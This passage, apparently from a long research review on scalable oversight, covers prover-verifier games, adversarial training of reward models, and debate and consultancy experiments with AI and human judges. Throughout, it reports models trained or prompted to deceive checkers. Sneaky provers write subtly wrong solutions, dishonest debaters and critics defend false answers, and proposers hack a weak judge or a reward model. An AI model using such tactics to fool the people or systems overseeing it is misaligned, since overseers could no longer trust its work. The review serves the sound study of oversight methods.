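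A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The provers trained against it wrote accurate solutions that people found hard to follow, although the human data for this run come from the same pilot. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model very like itself, but they could not rule out poor settings as the cause in either case.

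| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Training with helpful and sneaky roles | Training on the verifier's score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable, with weak provers | Some gain in robustness |
| 1/1,000 | Two attacks worked until round 4 | Some gain, with setbacks |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after round 0 within 8,000 steps | Among the largest gains |
| Equal | No gain in robustness over the rounds | Some gain |

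So the scheme worked best when the verifier was much weaker than the prover but still competent. This is encouraging if people are the weak checkers, but people differ from small language models in more than capability, and adults can readily do grade-school mathematics given enough time.

### Two studies with people

The larger of the two human studies contained no sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer. The contractors had 45 seconds per problem and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. If time ran out, they had to guess from what they had read. They made 15,983 judgements, roughly 210 each.

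The study's design guards against several obvious problems. Each contractor judged a random assignment of solutions, with balanced numbers of correct and wrong ones from each source. Nobody worked for more than four hours or found out whether their judgements were right. The analysis left out four people who did no better than chance, as well as the problems that a prover always or never solved in 128 attempts, about a third of the problems in each round.

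Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved far more problems.

The wrong solutions in this study were mistakes by a prover rewarded for being right, and the reported average accuracy combines contractors' results on wrong and correct solutions. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and contractors accept 70% of correct solutions and reject 70% of wrong ones in an early round, then accept 90% and reject 60% in a late one. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, even though they catch fewer errors. The reported average alone doesn't show whether this happened or contractors improved on both kinds of solution.

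It is also unclear what counts as a correct judgement, because the instructions told contractors to assess the whole solution, while elsewhere the paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is. The solution in the example task correctly adds up the weights of several animals to 260 pounds, but along the way it claims that a pink frog "is a green toad". A contractor should probably accept it, since the instructions asked for leniency about language, but a strict reader might not.

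The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who had one minute per problem. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues report this finding in their abstract next to the gain on helpful solutions, without mentioning that it came from the pilot.

| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
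| Contractors | 75 | 10 |
| Time per problem | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Solutions | Helpful prover, starting model, correctness-only prover | Sneaky prover, score-only prover |
| Order | Random assignment | Earliest round first, over a month |
| Trend over rounds | Higher accuracy on helpful solutions | Lower accuracy on sneaky solutions |

### Which way the pilot's flaws point

The contractors in the pilot judged the solutions in round order over a month, starting with round 0, so any change in the contractors during that month looks like a change in the solutions.

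If the human checkers got better with practice, their accuracy on late sneaky solutions would be higher than a newcomer's, and the pilot would understate how much harder those solutions had become. Fatigue or boredom would lower the later scores and exaggerate the fall in accuracy, perhaps accounting for all of it. Practice could also mislead checkers, since someone who learned from round 0 that wrong solutions contain absurd arithmetic might keep looking for it in round 3, where the error is more often a misread relation.

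The pilot partly tests whether fatigue explains the fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions. The same 10 people also judged the score-only solutions, again with the earliest round first, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Severe fatigue should have lowered it, unless the solutions were becoming easier to judge at about the same rate. But this is weak evidence, because there were so few people and these solutions covered only three rounds. The fall on sneaky solutions is probably not all due to fatigue, and it fits GPT-4's analysis, in which the late ones were sound apart from a few bad steps. How much of the fall is due to fatigue remains unknown.

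Even if the fall in human performance is real, it does not contradict the verifier's improvement. The improvement is that an attacker needs more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, while people were tested on the solutions the attacker ended up with. By the time a round stopped in the main experiment, those solutions fooled the verifier too. A longer search against a better verifier filters out crude errors, and the errors that remain may well be harder for people to spot.

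The verifier also trained on thousands of labelled examples of earlier deceptions before each new round, while the human checkers, as far as the published description goes, had no such training. Neither study addresses whether contractors would keep up if they too studied labelled sneaky solutions.

### The legibility tax and the decoupled game

Human checkers can become less accurate even when the prover isn't trained to deceive them. The correctness-only prover was trained without a verifier, using a program that compared its final answers with the known ones. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI,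 the contractors made nearly twice as many errors.

The helpful prover stayed readable but ended up less accurate than the correctness-only prover. OpenAI reports that it made half the accuracy gain, and Kim and Lee put final accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only one. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated this legibility tax, because their prover had to work out the answer in the same text it submitted for checking. They suggest that one model could reason freely and another could turn the result into a justification. They also note that stopping correctness-only training early would give a more readable but less accurate prover, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

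Kim and Lee's decoupled game carries out the suggestion with a frozen solver and a translator. The main change in the theory is to separate checkability from correctness, so a solution system that is sometimes wrong can still be checkable if the verifier accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Kim and Lee prove that, with idealised players, the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases where the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is never fooled.

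On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore almost exactly the solver's, so the tax almost has to disappear. Whether a checker can tell the solver's right answers from its wrong ones is harder to establish. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those the faithful translator has to write up a wrong answer. Training therefore reverses the sign of the reward when the solver is wrong, so a faithful translation that scores above its batch average loses points. Kim and Lee don't report how often the verifier rejected faithful translations of wrong answers.

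The sneaky translator's longer search in round 2 is weak evidence that the verifier became more robust. One model plays both translators, so the earlier doubt about shared weights applies here too, and Kim and Lee didn't train separate attackers to resolve it. In their verifier's training mixture, each round gets twice the weight of the one before, so slightly more than half of the mixture always comes from the newest translators. Favoring recent rounds may help a verifier catch the latest tricks at the risk of forgetting older ones.

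Kim and Lee also tried a verifier with a third as many parameters and saw little improvement in legibility, which is consistent with the 2024 failures at small sizes. However, they judged legibility only from sample outputs.

### Other adversarial training since 2024

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) also found that a checker can learn to resist a particular attack. They attacked the reward models used in RLHF, where there is usually no answer key, by training a model to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and another reward model scored poorly. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. They then added about 1,000 of the attacks to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. RLHF with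 the new reward models could run for three times as many steps without signs of reward hacking.

The deceptions in this case were crude. Some responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues could label them as bad without asking anyone, by assuming that a response on which two reward models disagree so sharply is worse than an ordinary one. That assumption would be much less safe for the 2024 sneaky solutions from late in training, which look like good work except for one misread number. Two reward models could easily make the same mistake about them, and the attack finds only responses on which the models disagree.

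*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) studied errors closer to the subtle kind. A generator rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution, and a checker judges whether the new step is correct. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the checker accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 if the step is still right. Both start as the same 8-billion-parameter model and take turns training, with five updates each. The checker's wrong examples come from past generators as well as the current one.

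This training produced a useful checker even though the checker was the same size as the generator. When solver models used it to choose among candidate steps, their accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest rival checker. But this doesn't overturn the 2024 failure with an equal-size verifier, because solver accuracy doesn't show whether the checker became harder for the generator to fool as training went on. Some labels may also be mistaken, because a program decided which rewritten steps were wrong by comparing their wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution.

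A checker can also appear hard to fool because it rejects too much. In Hammond and Adam-Day's code-checking games, verifiers learned only from exchanges in which they had reached the right verdict. This reinforced an early tendency to reject programs, both in debate and when a verifier worked alone. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer during training greatly reduced the problem. In every game they tried, it also lowered the number of programs on which the verifier always failed. The 2024 attacks are less exposed to this problem because the sneaky solutions had to match the scores of correct ones, which would have been easier if the verifier had scored everything low.

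An untrained deceiver may have little success. In a test reported in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, over as many as 12 exchanges. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. These rates come from only two prompts, and a prover trained against the verifier's scores could succeed much more often.

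These studies are also hard to compare because researchers use "legibility" in different senses. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the 2024 work ties legibility to whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, while other researchers ask whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. A sneaky solution can be legible in the second sense, so gains in readability are not evidence that anyone catches more deceptions.

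None of these later experiments reports how often people catch sneaky outputs from successive rounds, and no published replication of the pilot appears to exist as of October 2026. The only round-by-round record of people checking a trained sneaky prover's solutions is still the month of judgements by 10 contractors.

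## What happens to judge accuracy when debaters are strengthened by best-of-n selection?

Debate researchers mostly use best-of-*n* to strengthen the debaters, though Kirchner and colleagues used it to test a verifier. In 2024, judges of debates about short stories became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, but the gain was small or absent on other kinds of tasks. A 2026 experiment measured how often the judge's scores favour correct answers, and found that on coding problems, selecting for a higher win rate made the answers worse unless a critic took part.

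### Selection as a stand-in for training

Reinforcement learning gradually makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. Best-of-*n* does this at once and leaves the model unchanged. To see how large the effect is, suppose a debater has *N* equally likely arguments, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (worst) to *N* (best). The debater draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The best draw has rank *r* or lower only if every draw does, which happens with probability (*r*/*N*)^*n*. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below *r* gives the chance that the debater keeps the argument of rank *r*:

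(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

For a pool of 50 arguments, the chances are as follows.

| Argument's rank | No selection | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (best) | 2% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 49 | 2% | 15.2% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 2% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| Top five together | 10% | 65% | 88% |

With *n* = 10, the chance of selecting the best argument rises from 1 in 50 to almost 1 in 5, and only the top 11 arguments become more likely to be selected.

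A common measure of how far selection has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the outputs the selected model produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers had often treated log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact divergence for best-of-*n*, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is about 0.6 nats for *n* = 4, 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 2.0 for *n* = 20, and each doubling of *n* adds less than 0.7. It is nearly exact when the model almost never writes the same thing twice, as with long arguments, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. For example, selection can never move a model with two equally likely answers by more than log 2, about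 0.7 nats, however large *n* is.

Best-of-*n* selection also makes any single output at most *n* times as likely, because the output has to be among the *n* draws to be chosen. If a model would write some deceptive argument once in a million attempts, best-of-10 produces it at most once in 100,000. Training can make the argument much more common than that, because each update builds on the last. Best-of-*n* is therefore a fair way to find out which of a debater's existing habits the judge rewards, but not which new ones training might produce.

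### Stronger debaters on short stories

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word pieces). They kept only hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the wrong one that readers had rated most tempting. Only the two debaters could read the story. In each of three rounds, they wrote their arguments at the same time and could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

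In best-of-*n* selection, a debater wrote *n* arguments and kept the one that made GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged the main debates, most confident in the debater's answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored each argument without seeing the story. The scoring prompt needed an opponent, so Khan and colleagues inserted a stock reply that only claimed the other answer was better. Selection therefore favoured arguments that beat this stock reply, which may not be the ones that hold up best against a real rebuttal.

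Twenty debaters competed in a tournament. They were built from several language models with different amounts of best-of-n selection, and some also had another model criticise their drafts. Each debater met four opponents and argued both sides of 291 questions, which gave its ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides. The judge's accuracy was then measured on 400 other questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself.

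Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and the gap between its honest and dishonest ratings widened as the overall rating rose. Judge accuracy rose too. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters at *n* = 16, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right in 76% of debates, so the dishonest side won 24%. The judge was right 48% of the time without a debate and 92.5% of the time with the full story. On the Elo scale, a 76% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 196 points between honest and dishonest debaters.

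The choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, so much of the rise in accuracy comes from comparing different companies' models. But judge accuracy also rose with *n* in Khan and colleagues' results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. GPT-4-Turbo's skill as a debater levelled off after *n* = 16. At *n* = 32 they had also made sampling more random, which may have worsened the arguments enough to hide any further gain.

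In debate, best-of-*n* selection helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. One might expect the opposite, because when GPT-4-Turbo scored 16 candidate arguments, those for the wrong answer varied more in quality than those for the right one, which gave selection more weak arguments to discard. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, and that judge accuracy fell when debaters could not quote. Well-chosen quotations probably help the honest side more, because the story contains real evidence for its answer. Khan and colleagues expect debate to be much less useful where debaters cannot point to evidence that someone can check.

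The models may also have been poor liars. They had been trained with RLHF, which encourages honesty, and debaters assigned the wrong answer sometimes conceded. Concessions raise judge accuracy without the judge learning anything, and accuracy would be 100% if the dishonest debater always conceded. The tempting wrong answers reduced this problem, but Khan and colleagues say it is unclear how well debate would work with models that really are deceptive.

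### The same debates with human judges

Khan and colleagues used 21 human judges, trained and then filtered by their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In 953 judgements on 47 questions, the judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, with 480 judgements on 24 different questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues also read the wrong verdicts in debates to find their causes, and a verdict could have more than one. In 67% of them the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, in 26% it had failed to answer its opponent properly, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Stronger honest debaters should therefore improve human accuracy more than careful judging would.

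In a smaller experiment that supports this, people were less accurate with two weaker pairs of debaters (Claude 2.1 at *n* = 4 and GPT-3.5 at *n* = 16) than with the GPT-4-Turbo debaters. But the two weaker pairs had very similar results, although AI judges had rated Claude 139 points above GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues concluded that what persuades people differs from what persuades language models. If so, selecting debaters by how well they persuade an AI judge only roughly selects for persuading people. The evidence that human accuracy rises with debater strength also comes from only a few debaters and different sets of questions.

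### Why stronger consultants misled the judge

Khan and colleagues found that in consultancy, where nobody argues back, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge fell as *n* rose, the opposite of the trend in debate. Consultants defending the wrong answer improved more than those defending the right one. With the most persuasive consultants, AI judges were right only 54% of the time. They suggest that RLHF had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for incorrect ones.

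Julian Michael, whose team had introduced consultancy, objected to this comparison in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* because the AI judge was far too easy to exploit and sided with the consultant "like, 90 percent of the time". Such a judge has little accuracy to lose. Suppose half the consultants are right, and the judge accepts a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 and the consultants' win rate is (*a* + *b*)/2. If the win rate is 90%, *b* is at least 80% even when *a* is 100%, so accuracy can't be higher than 60%. Accepting 94% of the right consultants and 86% of the wrong ones would fit both the 90% win rate and the 54% accuracy.

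As the consultants' win rate approaches 100%, judge accuracy has to approach 50%, and consultants who are right gain less because they already won nearly every time. So the downward trend could reflect a gullible judge as much as a flaw in consultancy, and Arnesen and colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge for their self-play experiments. But stronger consultants also seem to have misled Khan and colleagues' human judges more, even though people were less gullible than the AI judge. The human judges did worse when the consultant was wrong, and the difference was larger with GPT-4-Turbo consultants than with the weaker models.

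### Nine tasks and weaker judges

Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team reported a broader test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the story experiments. Five tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with no hidden text, so any advantage the debaters had came from being more capable. The last task combined images with text. The debaters in the main test were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

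On the tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than when it answered alone. On the five tasks without one, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was within chance, and the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters did worse. Debate still beat consultancy on every task, though the team concedes that consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline.

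The team rated the strength of five debaters from their opening arguments alone, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with overall strength, and judge accuracy rose too. On the other tasks, ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters, and the advantage showed no clear trend. The team concluded that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, but by less than the earlier story experiments had suggested.

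Best-of-4 appears to have raised the debater's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. This would happen if selection made the honest and dishonest debaters more persuasive by about the same amount. The team described the result as a "mildly negative sign" for debate training, since best-of-*n* is meant to stand in for training. But their selection was weak. Choosing among four samples can move a model by at most 0.6 nats, and the debater's own model picked the argument it rated most persuasive, so the judge's preferences did not directly influence the choice.

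The team also let the debaters choose their answers, so a debater defended a wrong answer because it had made a mistake. The debater chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, so rewarding the consultant for winning would have reinforced its mistakes. When a second copy argued for the other answer, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but was somewhat less accurate on the right ones. Letting debaters choose is closer to what happens during training, but the team did not train any models, and it suspects that RLHF had also weakened its dishonest debaters.

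### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

The 2026 work is by the scalable oversight team of Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation. It measures proposer accuracy, which is how often the selected solution is correct. A judge can help a proposer improve without becoming more accurate itself, as long as its scores tend to favour correct solutions.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, for a total of more than 50,000 outputs at a cost of about $500. The critic was prompted to argue that the solution was wrong and never to concede, so it was dishonest whenever the solution was right. The proposer was also prompted not to concede in its rebuttals, so it was dishonest whenever its solution was wrong. The judge, usually the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, was asked whether the solution was correct,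 yes or no, and the proposer's score was the probability it gave to "yes".

The team then worked backwards through the tree. For each solution, it averaged the scores across critiques, weighting them by the best-of-*n* formula. It reversed the ranking so that the most damaging critiques counted most. Next, it ranked the solutions by these averages and applied the formula again to find how likely the proposer was to choose each one. When there were rebuttals, it started one level deeper and gave more weight to those that helped the proposer. Because the formula gives the probabilities directly, the team could vary each side's strength without generating new text.

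| | Largest *n* | What scored the candidates | Opponent's reply during scoring | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 32 | GPT-4-Turbo, also the main judge | A stock sentence | The judge's |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | 4 | The debater's own model | None | The judge's |
| Arcadia Alignment | 20 | The judge | 50 critiques of each solution | The proposer's |

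In an invented example with two solutions, the judge alone gives the wrong solution a score of 0.9 and the correct one 0.7. Each solution has two possible critiques. Depending on which critique it reads, the judge then gives the wrong solution 0.8 or 0.1 and the correct one 0.7 or 0.6. The proposer uses best-of-2, so it chooses the higher-ranked solution three times out of four.

| | Average score, wrong solution | Average score, correct solution | Proposer's win rate | Proposer accuracy |
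|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 85% | 25% |
| Ordinary critic | 0.45 | 0.65 | 60% | 75% |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.28 | 0.63 | 54% | 75% |

Without selection, the proposer would be right half the time. Selecting against the judge alone cuts its accuracy to 25% while raising its win rate from 80% to 85%. The critic reverses the ranking of the two solutions, which brings accuracy up to 75%. Strengthening the critic lowers the proposer's win rate again, but accuracy stays at 75% because the ranking is already right. A stronger critic can raise accuracy only by changing the ranking.

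### What happened in coding, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia's main test covered 28 questions in three domains: competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in 5% to 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

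On the coding problems, strengthening the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. The judge scored some wrong programs above correct ones, and best-of-n selection picked those programs. Even 20 samples were enough to produce this judge hacking. On the grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting on a weak judge's scores can help or hurt depending on the domain.

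When a critic was added, accuracy recovered on the coding problems and the proposer's win rate fell. Results on the Lean proofs improved similarly. A round of rebuttals raised accuracy further on the coding problems and the grid puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. The Lean rebuttals were probably persuading the judge to accept invalid proofs. The judge could not run Lean, so it had only its own knowledge to check confident claims about what a proof step does.

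The extra rounds also give the judge more text, much of it from a model stronger than the judge. To test whether the gain came only from extra computation, the team let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate transcript before answering. Debate did better than extra thinking on the coding problems and grid puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

### No detectable gain from a stronger critic

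Once a critic was present, strengthening it with best-of-10 made almost no difference to proposer accuracy in any of the three domains, and strengthening the rebuttals also had little effect. On the coding problems without rebuttals, the effect of a stronger critic was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked mildly positive when the proposer was also strong, but this gain was not distinguishable from chance. The 95% intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, widened as the critic got stronger.

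The selection formula explains the widening. At *n* = 10, the top five of the 50 critiques carry 65% of the weight, and at *n* = 20 they would carry 88%. The estimate for a strong critic depends on a handful of critiques per solution, and the average for each domain depends on about ten questions. Small gains from a stronger critic could easily go undetected. Arcadia's team says its results do not settle whether strengthening the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

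Results for individual coding problems varied more. On five of the ten, the stronger critic raised accuracy, mostly by finding a numerical case on which the program failed. One of these problems was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from one sample. For two arms of length 1, this formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic calculated that 6 was right, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

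Both critiques are mistaken. The first move always reaches the end of one arm. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two moves and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more moves on average and the answer is 5. The formula is wrong, but the winning argument against it contained a false number. The judge probably responded to a specific counterexample without checking it, and a critic attacking a correct formula could make one up just as easily. On another problem, no critic could find a working counterexample, and strengthening the critic made the proposer less accurate.

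A follow-up analysis posted with Arcadia Alignment's results gives another reason for the small effect. Extra critiques can help in two ways, since averaging over them gives a steadier score for each solution and choosing among them finds the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, but choosing made little difference except on coding problems with rebuttals. Even the ordinary critic in the tree had 50 critiques per solution, whereas a proposer in training might face only one. The finding that an ordinary critic is enough may therefore partly reflect averaging, and a single ordinary critique could do worse.

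The general pattern held for 30 more questions, chosen at random from those Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right, and for other debaters and judges. Letting the Qwen judge reason before answering on the coding problems improved its choices when there was no critic, but changed little else. The team gives several further reasons for caution, including that it did not test how much the results depend on the wording of the prompts. Sonnet also had no private space for reasoning, so a critic would often claim a flaw, work out in front of the judge that it was not one, and move on to another. This probably made the judge doubt the real flaw when it came.

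Arcadia's team calls success under best-of-*n* necessary but not sufficient for a form of debate to work in training. It cites earlier research in which accuracy followed a similar curve against win rate under selection and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning moving further along the curve, but warns that the correspondence is less simple with two players. Selection also treats each question separately, while training updates one set of weights on all of them. A phrase or tactic that fools the judge on many questions can therefore spread from one to the next during training, and the team did not test for this.

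## What happened to judge accuracy when debaters were trained by self-play?

Before 2025, two projects trained debaters by self-play, and judge accuracy rose by four to five points in each. Both used story questions like those on which Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. The first project, at Anthropic, also trained the judge, and the gain followed the judge's training. The second, at New York University, kept the judge frozen, so the gain must have come from the debaters.

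### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 as debater and judge on 1,586 questions and kept 500 others for testing. Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier Anthropic experiments had failed to engage with each other over several turns.

One model argued both sides of every question and was trained with PPO, the method Kirchner's group used for its provers. The judge gave each answer a raw score, and an argument's reward was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the judge scored the two answers 1.5 and 0.5, the argument for the first earned +1 and the argument for the second earned −1, regardless of which answer was right.

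At first, only the debater was trained, and it learned to defend wrong answers by conceding that the right answer looked correct at first glance, then claiming that a closer look favoured its own. The judge favoured arguments of this form. Radhakrishnan then began training the judge in parallel to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments, and the tactic stopped being a problem. A judge trained on the correct answers can easily learn to treat a phrase that regularly introduces false arguments as a warning sign.

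The judge was right on 73.1% of the test questions at step 0, 74.7% at step 25 and 77.7% at step 50. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge's improvement didn't come just from getting better at guessing from the wording of the questions.

Later accounts of this result disagree. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reports the rise from 73% to 78% alongside a gain of 100 Elo points for the debaters, and concludes that the system got better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Arnesen and colleagues write that the project failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy. They are describing different comparisons. The rise to 77.7% compares three snapshots of the judge, each averaged over all the debaters, weak and strong, so it measures the effect of training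 the judge. Radhakrishnan tested the effect of stronger debaters by plotting each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, and found no strong trend. Self-play had made the debaters more persuasive without making any given judge noticeably more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably due more to the limits of the models of the time than to a weakness of debate.

Training the judge also helped when the two debaters had unequal ratings. Judge accuracy depended heavily on the rating difference, but the judge from step 50 was notably less affected by it than earlier judges.

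A transcript from the strongest debater shows how a dishonest argument can use genuine evidence. The question is where a character named Dan took another named Blote, and the right answer is a prison. The debater arguing for the wrong answer, a time-machine factory, quotes a scene in which Dan finds a firm called Time, Incorporated in a directory and another in which he points out a building from the air. A program confirmed that all these quotations came from the story. The debater arguing for the prison quotes the machine passing through a barred door, but the program matched text strictly and marked this quotation as unverified. The judge had been told to trust only verified quotations, which favoured the wrong side.

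### How the New York University debaters trained

Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used the same story set-up as Khan and colleagues, with one debater always assigned the wrong answer, but with two turns instead of three. Each debater wrote its second speech after reading both opening speeches. The judge read all four speeches and gave a probability for each answer.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on 1,611 debate and consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments, with the human judges' verdicts and confidence as labels. Fine-tuning was meant to fix the original model's overconfident probabilities and its tendency to side with the consultant. It had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had trained. The fine-tuned judge was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often it was right. Roughly a tenth of the human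 verdicts were wrong, so the judge was not simply trained on the correct answers. It never trained on transcripts from the new debaters.

The debater was a version of Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model, that could take in a whole story. It first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. Self-play started from this supervised model.

Training then needed pairs of speeches that defended the same answer in the same situation, with a reward for each speech. Arnesen and colleagues obtained them with what they call branching rollouts. They chose one side of a debate as the target and had it write two openings, *a* and *b*. Each opening started its own version of the debate, and in each version the target wrote two alternative second speeches. This gave four complete debates for the judge to score. Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's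 answer is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that began with *a*, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that began with *b*. The reward for an opening is the average score of its debates, so *a* gets 0.7 and *b* gets 0.4. The reward for a second speech is the score of the one debate it appears in. This yields three pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches.

The model learned from these pairs through a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons between outputs. Standard DPO records only which output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was, by turning the difference in reward into a target probability that speech *a* is preferable to speech *b*:

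*P*(*a* over *b*) = σ(γ(*r*_a − *r*_b)), with γ = 7 for debate.

The model's own preference between speeches a and b depends on how much training has changed the probability of each. It equals σ(β(*L*_a − *L*_b)), where β = 0.5 and *L* is the logarithm of the ratio of a speech's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model from before this training. Training moves this preference towards the target, with a small extra term that favours the better speech.

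For the openings above, the rewards differ by 0.3, so the target is σ(2.1), or about 0.89. To reach it, *L*_a has to exceed *L*_b by 4.2, which makes *a* about 67 times as likely relative to *b* as it was at the start. If the rewards differed by only 0.05, the target would be 0.59 and the relative likelihood would have to double. Standard DPO would treat both pairs the same, even though a difference of 0.05 could be noise in the judge. After one round, debaters trained with the weighted version usually beat those trained with standard DPO.

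### What the accuracy curve follows

Training had two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs drawn from 1,252 questions. The first round's pairs came from debates by the supervised model, and the second's came from debates by the model from the first round. Each round restarted from the supervised model, so the second round kept the first round's data but not its weights.

All their results come from checkpoints saved during this last run. The curve of judge accuracy therefore follows a single model trained on a fixed set of recorded debates, in which opponents could not adapt to what the model was learning. By contrast, each new prover in Kirchner's experiments faced a verifier that had been trained on the tricks of earlier provers.

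Arnesen and colleagues measured debating skill by running a tournament between checkpoints, with sides swapped as in Khan's tournament. They converted the Elo ratings into each checkpoint's chance of beating an average checkpoint. That chance rose from 31% for the supervised model to 67% for the fully trained model, which won 82.5% of its direct matches against the supervised model.

Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the fully trained model than in debates between two copies of the supervised one. Arnesen and colleagues give a *p*-value below one in a million. Four points on 433 test questions is about 17 questions, which is too few for such a small *p*-value if each question counted once per checkpoint. The test must therefore have used repeated verdicts or the checkpoints in between. The result is good evidence that accuracy rose during this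 run, but it can't show how much the gain would vary across repeated training runs. The literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lists two later studies that trained debaters, both on mathematics, so the result on stories has apparently not been repeated.

### Three forms of consultancy

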